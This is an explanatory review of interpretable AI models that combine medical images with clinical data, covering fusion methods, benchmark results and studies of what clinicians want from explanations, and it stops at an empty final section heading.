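# Interpretable models that combine medical images with clinical data, and what clinicians need from their explanations

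## What are these models, and what does it mean to explain one?

A multimodal medical prediction model uses two or more kinds of data about the same patient to make a prediction, usually a probability. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) defines a modality as a distinct source or type of medical information. One modality may be an image, such as a scan, an X-ray or a photograph. Another may be clinical tabular data, which describes the patient in one row of named values, such as age, sex, blood tests and scores. Some models predict a diagnosis (which disease the patient has now) and others a prognosis (what will happen later). Most process the image with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. During training, a computer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until its outputs for past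 patients come close to the known answers.

Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, points out that radiologists already consider the reason for the scan, the patient's history and laboratory results alongside the image, and that a model with only the image has no access to this information unless it shows in the pixels. Combining the two kinds of data makes explanation harder, because a doctor can read and dispute a blood result in the table but can't read half a million brightness values in an image.

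### Four tasks

Alzheimer's disease leaves traces in brain scans, spinal fluid, blood and memory tests, so it is a natural case for models that combine them. *Don't PANIC* (Wolf, Pölsterl and Wachinger, 2023) describes PANIC, a model that classifies people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented. It uses a PET scan, which shows how much sugar each part of the brain uses, and a table of age, sex, education, three spinal-fluid measurements, four measurements from an MRI scan and 31 genetic variants. On data from 1,245 people, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each group) was 60.7%, compared with 33% for guessing.

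In *Machine learning for the prediction of amyloid PET positivity using plasma biomarkers*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a PET scan would show amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. These scans are expensive and many patients cannot get one, so a memory clinic could use a good prediction to decide who needs the scan. The model used blood proteins, a memory score, a gene, demographic data and brain measurements that software had taken from an MRI, but not the raw image itself. Among 170 patients in Florida, it reached an AUC of 0.891. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the team tested the Florida model on patients from a different study, the AUC fell to 0.636.

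One such model, a heart disease tool called CaRi-Heart, is on its way into ordinary hospitals. On 2 December 2026 NICE, which advises the health service in England, recommended it for everyone who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. *Standardized measurement of coronary inflammation using cardiovascular computed tomography* (Oikonomou, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier version works. A network outlines the fat around the coronary arteries, a trained analyst checks and edits the outlines, and software measures changes in the fat that accompany inflammation of the artery. A formula then combines this inflammation score, which allows for age and sex, with the amount of plaque, diabetes, smoking, blood lipids and blood pressure.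 The output is the chance of a fatal cardiac event within eight years, which is slightly different from the chance of a heart attack.

Doctors act on the result by prescribing statins or advising lifestyle changes. In an NHS pilot with more than 1,600 participants, about half received a first statin or a higher dose after the tool reclassified their risk. That figure comes from the Oxford centre, which backed the research. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a scoping review of November 2026, rates evidence from groups without ties to the developer as weaker.

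Nawaz and colleagues cite CheXNet as having reached radiologist-level accuracy in detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays alone. But a white patch on an X-ray can be infection, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, so an emergency doctor deciding about antibiotics also wants the temperature, oxygen level and white-cell count. Alfattni lists lung infection among the tasks for which researchers have combined images with other patient data, and warns that the gains in such chest studies cannot be compared directly because the patients, outcomes and tests differed.

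Some of these models predict how well a patient will recover from a stroke. *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (Herzog, Brändli and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether patients will be living independently three months after a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. It uses an MRI scan and a table of demographic facts, risk factors and admission findings from 407 patients. *Advanced Multimodal AI for Predicting Long-Term Functional Outcomes After Ischemic Stroke* (McBride, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a head CT, the admission notes and a table from 6,915 patients. Its predictions are intended for the first hour in hospital, when doctors decide on clot-dissolving drugs, clot removal, surgery and, in severe cases, the aims of care. Some patients in Herzog's study had their MRI as late as three days after the first symptoms, so a prediction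 from that scan would come too late for most of these decisions.

### From a scan and a table to a probability

A computer stores a scan as a block of brightness values. Herzog and colleagues reduced each brain scan to 128 × 128 × 28 points, or 458,752 numbers. Their network is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the block. Each filter in the first layer is a 3 × 3 × 3 cube of weights. At each position, the network multiplies 27 brightness values by the filter's 27 weights and adds up the products. The total is high where the scan matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and bright tissue, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, so they detect larger and more complicated patterns. The last of these layers has 64 filters, and the network averages each of their maps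 into a single value. The remaining layers reduce these 64 values to one number, the scan's contribution to the prediction.

Other networks work differently. The one McBride and colleagues used cuts a head CT into 512 small cubes and processes each as a unit. *Best of Both Worlds* (Hager, Menten and Rueckert, 2023) turned each heart MRI into a list of 2,048 numbers. Whichever network is used, the numbers in the list aren't labelled with what they measure. The fortieth might reflect brain shrinkage, the patient's age, the make of the scanner or some mixture of these, and there is no way to tell from the list alone.

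A table is different, as a fictional patient shows. Mrs Berg is 71 and has noticed her memory getting worse. She has had an MRI scan of the brain. Her blood level of p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises with Alzheimer's changes in the brain, is 0.75 pg/mL (picograms, or trillionths of a gram, per millilitre). She scored 26 out of 30 on a short test of memory and thinking. Nobody has tested her APOE gene, one variant of which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Her doctor wants to know how likely it is that a PET scan would show amyloid.

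Every entry in Mrs Berg's row has a name and most have a unit, but developers still have to prepare the row for a model. *Deep Multi-modal Fusion of Image and Non-image Data in Disease Diagnosis* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. Developers convert categories such as sex to zeros and ones. From each numerical entry, they subtract the average, then divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that all the numerical entries are on a similar scale.

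This can make a result look odd. *Predicting PET amyloid positivity in the intermediate plasma p-tau217 group* describes two cut-offs with an uncertain zone between them, from 0.4 to 0.63 pg/mL on one commercial test. Mrs Berg's result on that test was 0.75 pg/mL, which is above the zone, so her doctor calls it raised. But in Liang's Florida group, where 40% of the patients had amyloid, the average on the same test was 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.52. On that scale her value becomes (0.75 − 0.69) / 0.52, or about 0.1, so it is correct to call it almost exactly average for that group as well as raised. The patients in Liang and colleagues' outside check had a p-tau217 test from another manufacturer, which may partly explain why accuracy dropped so far.

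Clinical tables also have missing values. According to Cui and colleagues, developers often discard a variable that is missing for many patients, and fill smaller gaps with the average or with values from similar patients. Some add a marker for "missing". Hager and colleagues estimated each missing value from all the other variables, and repeated the process until the estimates settled. Wolf and colleagues gave every variable its own term for a missing value, so a missing result can itself change the prediction. This makes some sense, since doctors order a spinal tap for a reason, and whether a patient had one can therefore be informative.

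The last step is to turn the evidence into a probability. Many models do this by adding up the evidence as log-odds. If the probability of an event is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and 20% gives −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add contributions together and still get a valid probability. If it added percentage points instead, two findings worth 30 points each would raise a 50% chance to 110%.

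In the model that Herzog and colleagues built, the sum has this form:

log-odds = scan term + (weight₁ × entry₁) + (weight₂ × entry₂) + …

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total *z* back into a probability. Adding one unit to an entry multiplies the odds by e^weight, called the odds ratio, which depends heavily on the unit used. *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181* gives odds ratios for amyloid of about 100 per pg/mL of p-tau217 and 1.1 per year of age. These ratios can't be compared directly as measures of importance, because one year is a small change in age, while 1 pg/mL is more than Mrs Berg's entire p-tau217 reading.

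PANIC also adds up contributions, but it gives each numerical entry its own curve instead of a single weight. Suppose that a model of that kind produced the following for Mrs Berg (the contributions are invented):

| Part of the sum | Value | Contribution to the log-odds of amyloid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.6 |
| Brain scan | MRI | +0.5 |
| p-tau217 | 0.75 pg/mL | +1.3 |
| Memory test | 26 out of 30 | +0.2 |
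| Age | 71 | 0.0 |
| APOE gene | missing | 0.0 |
| **Total** | | **+1.4** |

A total log-odds of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 80%. Without the 1.3 from the blood test, the total would be 0.1, or about 52%. The same 1.3 would raise a patient already at 95% only to about 99%, so a contribution in log-odds does not translate into a fixed number of percentage points.

### Four distinctions

Some models are interpretable by design. They need no separate explanation because the user sees the quantities that produce the prediction. SPAN-100, an older stroke score that McBride and colleagues used for comparison, adds the patient's age to a score for stroke severity and predicts a poor outcome if the sum is 100 or more. An 82-year-old with a severity score of 20 has a total of 102, and anyone at the bedside can check the addition. SPAN-100 is also crude, and its AUC for outcomes at 90 days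 was about 0.16 below that of McBride's model.

When a model is not readable, developers can compute a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a prediction after it has been made. For an image, this is usually a heatmap, a colouring meant to show which regions influenced the prediction, such as a red patch over the damaged tissue on a stroke patient's scan. For a table, it is often a set of Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. One model can combine readable parts with post-hoc explanations, as Herzog's does with readable weights for the table and heatmaps for the scan. Wolf and colleagues wanted both halves to be readable, so their model compares the scan with prototypes, which are stored examples from training. Concept bottleneck models first predict named clinical findings and then derive the diagnosis from those alone.

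An explanation can look right and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how sensible it looks to an expert. If a heatmap for Mrs Berg highlighted the hippocampus, a region that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, her neurologist would probably find it plausible, even if the prediction was based on another part of the scan. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. PANIC's terms showed that one genetic variant lowered its predicted odds of Alzheimer's disease, contrary to earlier research. This was useful because it exposed a probable error in the model.

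Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction, not why they mattered. When Herzog and colleagues trained a network on scans alone, the heatmaps for patients with a poor predicted outcome highlighted the frontal lobes, which a doctor could easily have taken for stroke damage. When the team added age as an input, those regions were no longer highlighted. They interpret this as a sign that the network had been using the scan as a proxy for age, which fits the result, although they did not test it directly.

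The table for Mrs Berg explains one prediction, not the whole model. To describe PANIC as a whole, Wolf and colleagues plotted the curve for each table entry over its full range and averaged the size of each input's contribution over all the training patients. The PET scan had the most influence on average, but a spinal-fluid result might matter more for a particular patient. The plots also revealed problems that a single prediction would not show, such as an odd bend in the age curve near 60, where the training data included few patients.

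The remaining distinction is between a clinician's trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how much the system's advice changes what the clinician decides. A cardiologist who gives CaRi-Heart top marks on a questionnaire but prescribes exactly as before trusts it without relying on it. The new statin prescriptions in the NHS pilot suggest that doctors relied on the tool, but they don't show what the doctors thought of it or whether the changes were right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when its judgement is better than one's own and not following it when it is worse.

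### What a doctor might ask

Mrs Berg's doctor sees a figure of 80% on the screen and must decide whether to order a PET scan and what to tell her in the meantime. This raises four questions.

- **Which evidence counted?** In the invented example most of the push came from the blood test. This matters because the doctor had already seen that the result was raised. If the doctor now treats the 80% as a second opinion that agrees with the blood test, the same evidence counts twice.
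- **Was it read correctly?** For p-tau217 the doctor can compare the number with the laboratory report, and check the unit and the manufacturer. The scan's +0.5 is much harder to check. It could reflect real shrinkage, ordinary ageing or a patient who moved in the scanner.
- **What is missing?** Mrs Berg has no APOE result, and the doctor needs to know whether the model ignored the gap, filled it with a guess or treated it as a sign in its own right. Some facts were never in the table at all, such as a recent bereavement or a new sleeping pill, either of which can affect memory. The opposite fault is an input that should not be there. Alfattni gives the example of a model that receives the final diagnostic report while predicting the diagnosis from the same examination.
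- **What would change the answer?** If a repeat blood test came back normal, the probability might fall to near 50%, and that alone could justify repeating it before an expensive scan. The question is about the model's output, however, and not about the patient's brain. A better score on the memory test would lower the predicted probability without removing any amyloid.

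## Does adding clinical data to an image improve the prediction?

Adding clinical data to an image usually improves the prediction. The evidence that adding an image to clinical data improves it is much weaker. If a model with only Mrs Berg's age, blood test and memory score would do as well as one that also has her scan, her doctor gains little from an explanation of what the scan contributed. A fair test therefore needs a model with only the image, one with only the clinical data and one with both, but many papers leave out the one with only the clinical data.

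### Ways to combine the inputs

The simplest method is late fusion. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the clinical data, and the model combines the two lists only near the end. It can join them end to end (concatenation) and give each number a weight. If the lists are the same length, it can also keep the larger number at each position ("Max") or multiply the two numbers.

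Joining image and clinical features creates two problems. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *AMF-MedIT*, point out that a common image network produces 2,048 numbers and a common table network 128, so most of the weights in the next layer apply to the image, whether or not it is the better evidence. They set the two lengths in proportion to how well each input predicts on its own. The second problem arises if only one layer follows the join, because each image feature then has the same weight for every patient. Some shrinkage of the hippocampus is ordinary at 85 and worrying at 60, but such a model can't change the weight it gives shrinkage according to age.

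Pölsterl, Wolf and Wachinger (2021), in *Combining 3D Image and Tabular Data*, designed DAFT (Dynamic Affine Feature Map Transform) to let the table change how the network processes the image. It rescales and shifts the map that each filter in a convolutional network produces:

F′_c = α_c × F_c + β_c

F_c is the map from filter *c*, α_c is its scale and β_c is its shift. A small extra network computes the scale and shift for every map from the patient's tabular data and the average value of each map. A scale of 2 doubles the values in a map, and a scale of 0 erases them. For an older patient, DAFT could in principle reduce the scale of a map that responds to shrinkage. DAFT adjusts the maps late in the network, where they capture large structures and not just edges. Wolf and colleagues later used DAFT as a comparison for PANIC.

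Contrastive pretraining uses the table in a different way. In the method that Hager and colleagues developed, known as MMCL, the first stage of training needs no diagnoses. Two networks turn each person's heart MRI and table into lists of 128 numbers, and training pulls the two lists for the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. For the image of person *j*, the quantity to minimise is

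−log [ exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ exp(s_jk/τ) ]

where s_jk is the similarity between the image of person *j* and the table of person *k*, the sum runs over everyone else in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count. The developers then discard the table network and train a predictor on the image alone. This suits a clinic that has the scan but not the 120 clinical facts in the research database. The table entries that mattered most in this process described the size and shape of the heart, which makes sense because they are visible in the scan.

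*TIP* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) kept both inputs, the image and the clinical table, at prediction time and added two training tasks. In one, the network classifies whether an image and a table belong to the same person. In the other, half of a table's entries are hidden, and the network fills them in from the image and the remaining entries. With 30% of the numerical entries missing, TIP's typical error in filling them was 0.60 standard deviations, against 0.68 for the best rival method and 1.02 for inserting the average. An error of that size still makes for a rough estimate of any one patient's blood pressure.

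The newest systems build on TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of past patients with known outcomes and a new patient's row, and returns a prediction without further training. It works best on small datasets, which are common in medicine. *TIME* (Luo, Yuan and Xu, 2025) used an unmodified TabPFN to turn each patient's row into a list of numbers, then combined it with the image's list by late fusion or DAFT. TabPFN accepts tables with missing entries. On a chest X-ray dataset in which all 820 patients had missing entries, average accuracy was 91.5% with the gaps left in and 89.6% with the gaps filled by the median. The test set had only 164 patients, so the difference is about three patients.

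Kim, Song and Kim (2026), in *MultiModalPFN*, instead turned the image into extra table columns, which TabPFN processes alongside the clinical ones. They found that adding too many image columns can reduce accuracy, because TabPFN uses attention, which divides a fixed total weight among the columns. If 128 image columns sit beside 11 clinical ones and all are equally useful, the image gets about 92% of the weight. When the team repeated the same 32 image columns four times, which added no information, accuracy on skin lesions fell from 84.2% to 82.4%. To address this, they compressed the image into 24 columns.

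### VT-Bench

These methods come from separate papers with different data and baselines. *VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested many of them under one protocol. It covers 23 models and 14 datasets with over 756,000 samples. Three of the datasets contain written questions about images and tables, and the medical one pairs chest X-rays with hospital records. The best model on that dataset, a since-superseded preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered 28% of the questions correctly.

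The other 11 datasets are prediction tasks, six of them medical. The team tested two image-only models, three table-only models, seven specialised models that combine images with tabular data, and two general vision-language models. Of the seven, MMCL and a similar method, CHARMS, use the tabular data only in training, while the other five also use it to make predictions. The table below gives each group's best accuracy, followed by its best AUC, for the four medical classification tasks. The two figures can come from different models.

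| Task | Samples | Image only | Table only | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3,287 | 0.574 / 0.794 | 0.546 / 0.809 | 0.503 / 0.758 |
| Skin lesions | 2,298 | 0.578 / 0.805 | 0.839 / 0.971 | 0.752 / 0.947 |
| Heart attack | 44,245 | 0.964 / 0.649 | 0.917 / 0.778 | 0.728 / 0.765 |
| Pneumonia | 74,064 | 0.719 / 0.616 | 0.699 / 0.629 | 0.723 / 0.643 |

On three of the four tasks, the best single-input model beat the best combined model on both measures. Pneumonia was the exception, by a small margin. The vision-language models did not change this pattern. The better one, Qwen3-VL, reached 0.709 on skin lesions after training on that task.

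The two remaining medical tasks, predicting length of stay and respiratory rate from a chest X-ray and clinical data, are weak evidence either way, because no model explained more than about 12% of the variation between patients. Multiplication had a typical error of over 21 million breaths per minute on respiratory rate, because it can magnify large numbers without limit. Across all 11 tasks, plain joining had the best average rank of the specialised combined models, at 5.4, about the same as TabPFN on the table alone, at 5.3.

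Jia and colleagues also measured how much each model depended on each input. Their modality contribution ratio starts with the model's error when it has both inputs. They then replace the image's list of numbers with the average list from the training data, which carries no information about the patient, and record how much the error rises. They do the same for the table. If the two rises are Δ_I and Δ_T, the ratio for the image is

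Δ_I / (|Δ_I| + |Δ_T|)

and the ratio for the table has Δ_T on top. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of patients with both inputs, 22% without the image and 38% without the table. The rises are 2 and 18 points, so the image's share is 10% and the table's 90%. A negative share means that the error fell when the input was removed. This is negative transfer: the model did worse because of an input that should have helped it.

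On the skin data, four methods (TIP, Max, joining and DAFT) drew 0% from the image and 100% from the table, and replacing every photograph with an average one left their accuracy unchanged. Negative transfer, where removing an input improves the result, was common elsewhere. It occurred in nine of the 24 combinations of these four methods and the six medical datasets. For TIP on the pneumonia data, removing either the image or the table improved the result.

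### Is fusion to blame?

Jia and colleagues conclude that existing fusion methods do not combine data as different as images and clinical data well. They may be right, but their results also depend on how well the image networks were trained and how the team measured performance.

Accuracy is misleading in the heart attack row. Hager and colleagues note that so few people in this database have had a heart attack that a model can reach about 97% accuracy by always answering "no". The image network ViT had an accuracy of 0.964, against 0.670 for ResNet-50, but ViT's other scores fit that pattern almost exactly. Its AUC was only 0.649, against 0.550 for ResNet-50, so it was somewhat better at ranking patients but far less good than its accuracy suggests. By AUC, the best heart attack model was TabPFN using the table alone, at 0.778, followed closely by TIP using both inputs, at 0.765.

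The contribution ratio has the same flaw because, for classification, it is based on accuracy. For heart attacks, removing the table improved the accuracy of both Max and joining. The table may have interfered with their predictions, or they may have predicted "no" more often without it and gained accuracy that way.

The ratio also depends on what replaces the missing input. With joining on the length-of-stay task, the image's share was 40% when the replacement was the average list, 96% when it was a list of zeros and 4% when it was a list of minimum values. On the three datasets where the team tried alternatives, the sign of the ratio matched the original only 63.4% of the time. So a single negative value is weak evidence of negative transfer, and the exact percentages should be given little weight.

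The image network apparently learned nothing from the skin photographs, so the combined models had nothing to use from it. This explains the 0% more simply than a failure of fusion does. On the photographs alone, ResNet-50, the usual image network in these combined models, had an accuracy of 0.370 and a macro-F1 (a score that counts all six diagnoses equally) of 0.09. A model would get the same figures by giving every lesion the same diagnosis. The photographs themselves are informative, since Luo and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same collection and reached 68.0%.

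The table in this task was also unusually predictive. It records whether the lesion itched, grew or bled, and whether a doctor had taken a biopsy. Doctors biopsy lesions that worry them, so the table-only accuracy of 0.839 partly reflects a dermatologist's judgement.

Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. On the skin data, Kim and colleagues report 76.6% for MMCL and 78.8% for TIP, while VT-Bench reports 37.0% and 71.5%. For heart attacks, ResNet-50 using the scan alone has an AUC of 0.724 in Hager's paper, 0.595 in Du's and 0.550 in VT-Bench, although all three used heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British research database. The papers used different versions of the data and different training settings. These gaps are larger than most of the gains papers claim for a new fusion method.

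A better image network may not improve the prediction much when most of the information is in the clinical data. When Du and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with ViT in TIP, the AUC on their two heart tasks changed by less than two points.

### Cases in which the combination helped

The largest published gains are over the image alone. In Du's heart attack test, with 36,167 people, simply joining the scan to 75 clinical entries raised the AUC from 0.595 to 0.850. TIP, which uses extra training, scored between 0.845 and 0.856. DAFT scored 0.563, below the scan alone, yet it was among the best methods for coronary artery disease with the same scans and clinical data. Du's main comparison has no model that uses only the clinical data, so the gain over the scan could come entirely from that data. Luo's comparisons also lack such a model.

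MMCL is a clearer case of clinical data improving an image model, because it predicts from the image alone. Among 40,874 people, pretraining with tabular clinical data as well as images raised the AUC for heart attacks from 0.724 to 0.764. This supports using clinical data in training, but it doesn't show whether a doctor who has both kinds of data should give both to the model.

Three papers do include the table-only comparison, and all of them found a gain:

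- **Time to dementia.** Pölsterl and colleagues measured how often a model correctly ranked which of two patients would develop dementia sooner. The score was 0.599 for the MRI scan, 0.719 for the table and 0.748 for DAFT with both. But the scores varied between test groups by more than the gain of 0.029, with standard deviations of 0.077 for the table and 0.045 for DAFT. The table also held spinal-fluid and PET results, which become abnormal before an MRI does.
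- **Skin lesions and mammograms.** On the 2,298 skin photographs, Kim and colleagues report 82.2% for TabPFN with the table and 85.2% for MultiModalPFN with both. With 460 lesions in the test set, that is about 14 more correct diagnoses. On two sets of mammograms the gains were two and three points.
- **Deterioration in hospital.** *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) gives AUCs of 0.632 for the chest X-ray, 0.825 for the hospital records and 0.835 for both. An older system, MedFuse, gained more from combining, going from 0.760 with the records to 0.819 with both. The newer records-only model beat that older combined model, so much of what the X-ray seemed to add was also available from a better reading of the records.

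The deterioration study also scored the models on selective prediction, in which a model can withhold a prediction when it is too uncertain. The image helped more here, raising the AUC from 0.807 with the records alone to 0.857 with both. This may be the more useful result in practice, since a hospital could send the uncertain cases to a doctor.

Kim's and Pölsterl's test patients came from the same datasets as their training patients, so neither gain has been tested on outside data, where Liang's amyloid model did much worse. An image network could lose more performance on outside data than a model that uses only clinical data, because scanners and cameras differ between hospitals. On present evidence, adding a well-trained image network to a good clinical model probably improves its performance by a few points, while adding a poorly trained one doesn't help or makes the predictions worse.

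### What an ignored image does to an explanation

The skin models took a photograph as input but made no measurable use of it. Software could still produce a heatmap for each photograph. Heatmap programs commonly rescale the colours for each image, so the most influential region is bright red even if its influence was close to zero. If the red region fell on the lesion, a dermatologist would reasonably conclude that the model had used that part of the photograph, when the diagnosis had come from the answers about itching and bleeding and from the biopsy entry.

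Before drawing a heatmap, a developer can check whether the model uses the photograph by replacing it with another patient's and seeing whether the predicted probability changes. If the probability stays at 80% whichever photograph is used, a heatmap of the photograph can't explain the prediction. The developer has to compare predictions patient by patient, because overall accuracy can stay the same when some predictions improve and others get worse by the same amount. This check gives a rough answer about one input. Dividing a prediction fairly between inputs that overlap takes more work, usually with Shapley values.

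## What do clinicians say they need from an explanation?

Clinicians mostly say they want evidence that a model works on patients like theirs. They want an explanation of a particular prediction mainly when it disagrees with their own view, or when the reason behind it would change what they do next. Most of the recent interviews concern models that use only tables or questionnaires, so we have to partly infer what clinicians need from a model that also uses a scan.

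*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2019) surveyed clinicians and translated their needs into types of explanation that engineers could build. For *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The researchers wanted to know what information doctors need when they start using a diagnostic assistant, because they thought accurate predictions alone would not be enough for doctors to work well with it.

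The studies from 2025 and 2026 had only 5 to 16 participants each. Clinicians in them say they need explanations to decide whether to use a tool at all, to judge a single prediction, to justify that prediction to someone else, and to learn.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in Dutch academic hospitals and specialist institutes. Five of the clinicians had experience with prediction models, two with imaging tools and one with chatbots. Most wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One wondered whether a model trained only on N1 cancer patients would suit an N2 patient,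 whose cancer has spread further in the lymph nodes. The question is sensible, since Liang's amyloid model performed poorly on outside patients.

The clinicians also wanted performance figures they could use. One said an AUC of 0.88 doesn't make a model good if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. The AUC summarises performance across all cut-offs, but a clinic has to choose one. At Mrs Berg's clinic, a low cut-off would send more people for unnecessary PET scans, and a high one would miss more people with amyloid.

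They also wanted specific warnings about where a tool fails. Mingels and colleagues mention that doctors wrongly used a breast cancer tool meant for patients who have finished treatment to choose the first treatment. The AI experts suggested that software could refuse to make predictions for patients outside its scope. The clinicians were divided. One said a doctor should decide whether an age limit applies, because some people in their 60s function like people over 70. Several also doubted that anyone would read another pop-up.

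To find out how to present all this, the team showed participants three descriptions of the same model. These were a Model Card (a short technical summary for developers), Model Facts (which resembles the fact box for a drug) and TRIPOD-AI (a reporting checklist for journal articles). Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best, but it lacked the size of the training data and the exclusion criteria, which they considered essential. They suggested putting a short summary inside the software, with the details available in one click.

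Only 8 of the 26 clinicians the team invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Clinicians who don't have time for an interview may not have time to read a detailed explanation either.

### Judging one prediction

Once a tool is in use, clinicians don't want an explanation every time. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) asked 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina to think aloud while they used a mock-up of a tool for predicting viral failure, which is when treatment stops controlling the virus. The mock-up displayed laboratory results, some social history and the factors behind the risk level, but no images. One clinician said they would open the explanation only if the tool's risk level differed from their own impression of the patient, and Wu and colleagues found this to be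 the usual pattern.

This saves time, but a clinician who checks only the disagreements will miss cases where they and the model agree on a wrong answer. A psychologist in a Danish study said they trusted the model more because it agreed with them, then added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

Several of the HIV staff wanted an explanation they could act on. "I need something to intervene on. I don't need a risk assessment," said one, who could already see the viral load. This clinician imagined seeing a risk of 67% divided into 20 points for drug use, 15 for missed medication and 15 for homelessness, and then perhaps calling a social worker about housing. But as with Mrs Berg's memory score, a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the real one. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, says more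 generally that an input's contribution to a prediction does not identify a cause or an effective treatment. Housing may well help, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the model.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The tool used hospital records, without images, to warn up to eight hours ahead that a patient might deteriorate. For each of two patients, the screen showed two lists of the three main factors behind the alert, each produced by a different explanation method. For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top, while the other left it out. For the second, both lists included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

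The clinicians were mostly unconcerned. One doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff are responsible for finding out what is wrong. That attitude makes sense for an alarm meant to bring someone to the bedside, where they will check every vital sign anyway, but much less sense in the HIV clinic, where one list might lead to a change of drug and the other to a call about housing.

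Both alerts were also correct. The clinicians said they could tolerate conflicting explanations as long as the prediction was accurate, but on a real ward nobody yet knows whether it is. Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether conflicting explanations would help anyone spot a false alarm, which is when they might be most useful.

Clinicians also want to see how certain a model's predictions are. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The model uses questionnaires and demographic data to predict which of four treatments suits a patient, those for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It makes each prediction 100 times with a different random 5% of the network switched off, and plots the results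 as a rounded shape for each treatment. The shape's position shows the probability, and its width shows how much the 100 predictions varied.

The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. One said that if the shapes overlapped too much, the team should review the case. They also liked seeing the evidence against a prediction next to the evidence for it. All five objected that the model ignored what patients had written in their own words, from which they said they normally learn the most. A patient's answers can suggest a clear case of depression while the written text shows that the patient is applying for the wrong treatment.

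### Justifying it to someone else

An explanation that satisfies a doctor may still be no use for persuading a colleague. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, tested this with eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. Each physician read ten real case reports about patients who had briefly lost consciousness, made a diagnosis and explained it in their own words. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. There were no images. The physicians then rated three computer-generated arguments for each case:

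- **Attribution:** because the patient has features A and B, the diagnosis is most likely epilepsy.
- **Counterfactual:** if A and B had been different, it would most likely have been a faint.
- **Exclusion:** because of A and B, a faint can most likely be ruled out.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the clearest and most plausible, but most said they wouldn't use anything like the three arguments to explain the case to a colleague. Yet their own explanations often had the same form. For example, they frequently ruled out other diagnoses, even though they gave the exclusion arguments low scores.

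In follow-up interviews, the clinicians said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases. Their own explanations were more specific and often combined several patterns, such as calling a case typical and then adding that nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

These ratings are weak evidence of whether the arguments matched the model. If the two most influential features were not on a list that medical experts had drawn up for that diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them with less influential features that were on it. This made the arguments more plausible but less faithful to the model.

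One of the Australian doctors raised the opposite worry, that a prediction could be too persuasive. The doctor feared that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data more than someone's intuition. A junior doctor with a well-founded suspicion could be overruled because the tool's prediction disagreed.

Patients need a different kind of justification. Some of the HIV staff wanted to show patients a graph of their viral load and what happens to it when they stop taking their medicine. The graph explains the disease and the treatment, and would work just as well without a prediction model. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) cites studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in which lists of individual risk factors helped clinicians explain results to patients. It also argues that explanations matter more in poorer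 countries, where a doctor often can't order another test or ask a specialist to check the model's answer.

### Learning about the tool and from it

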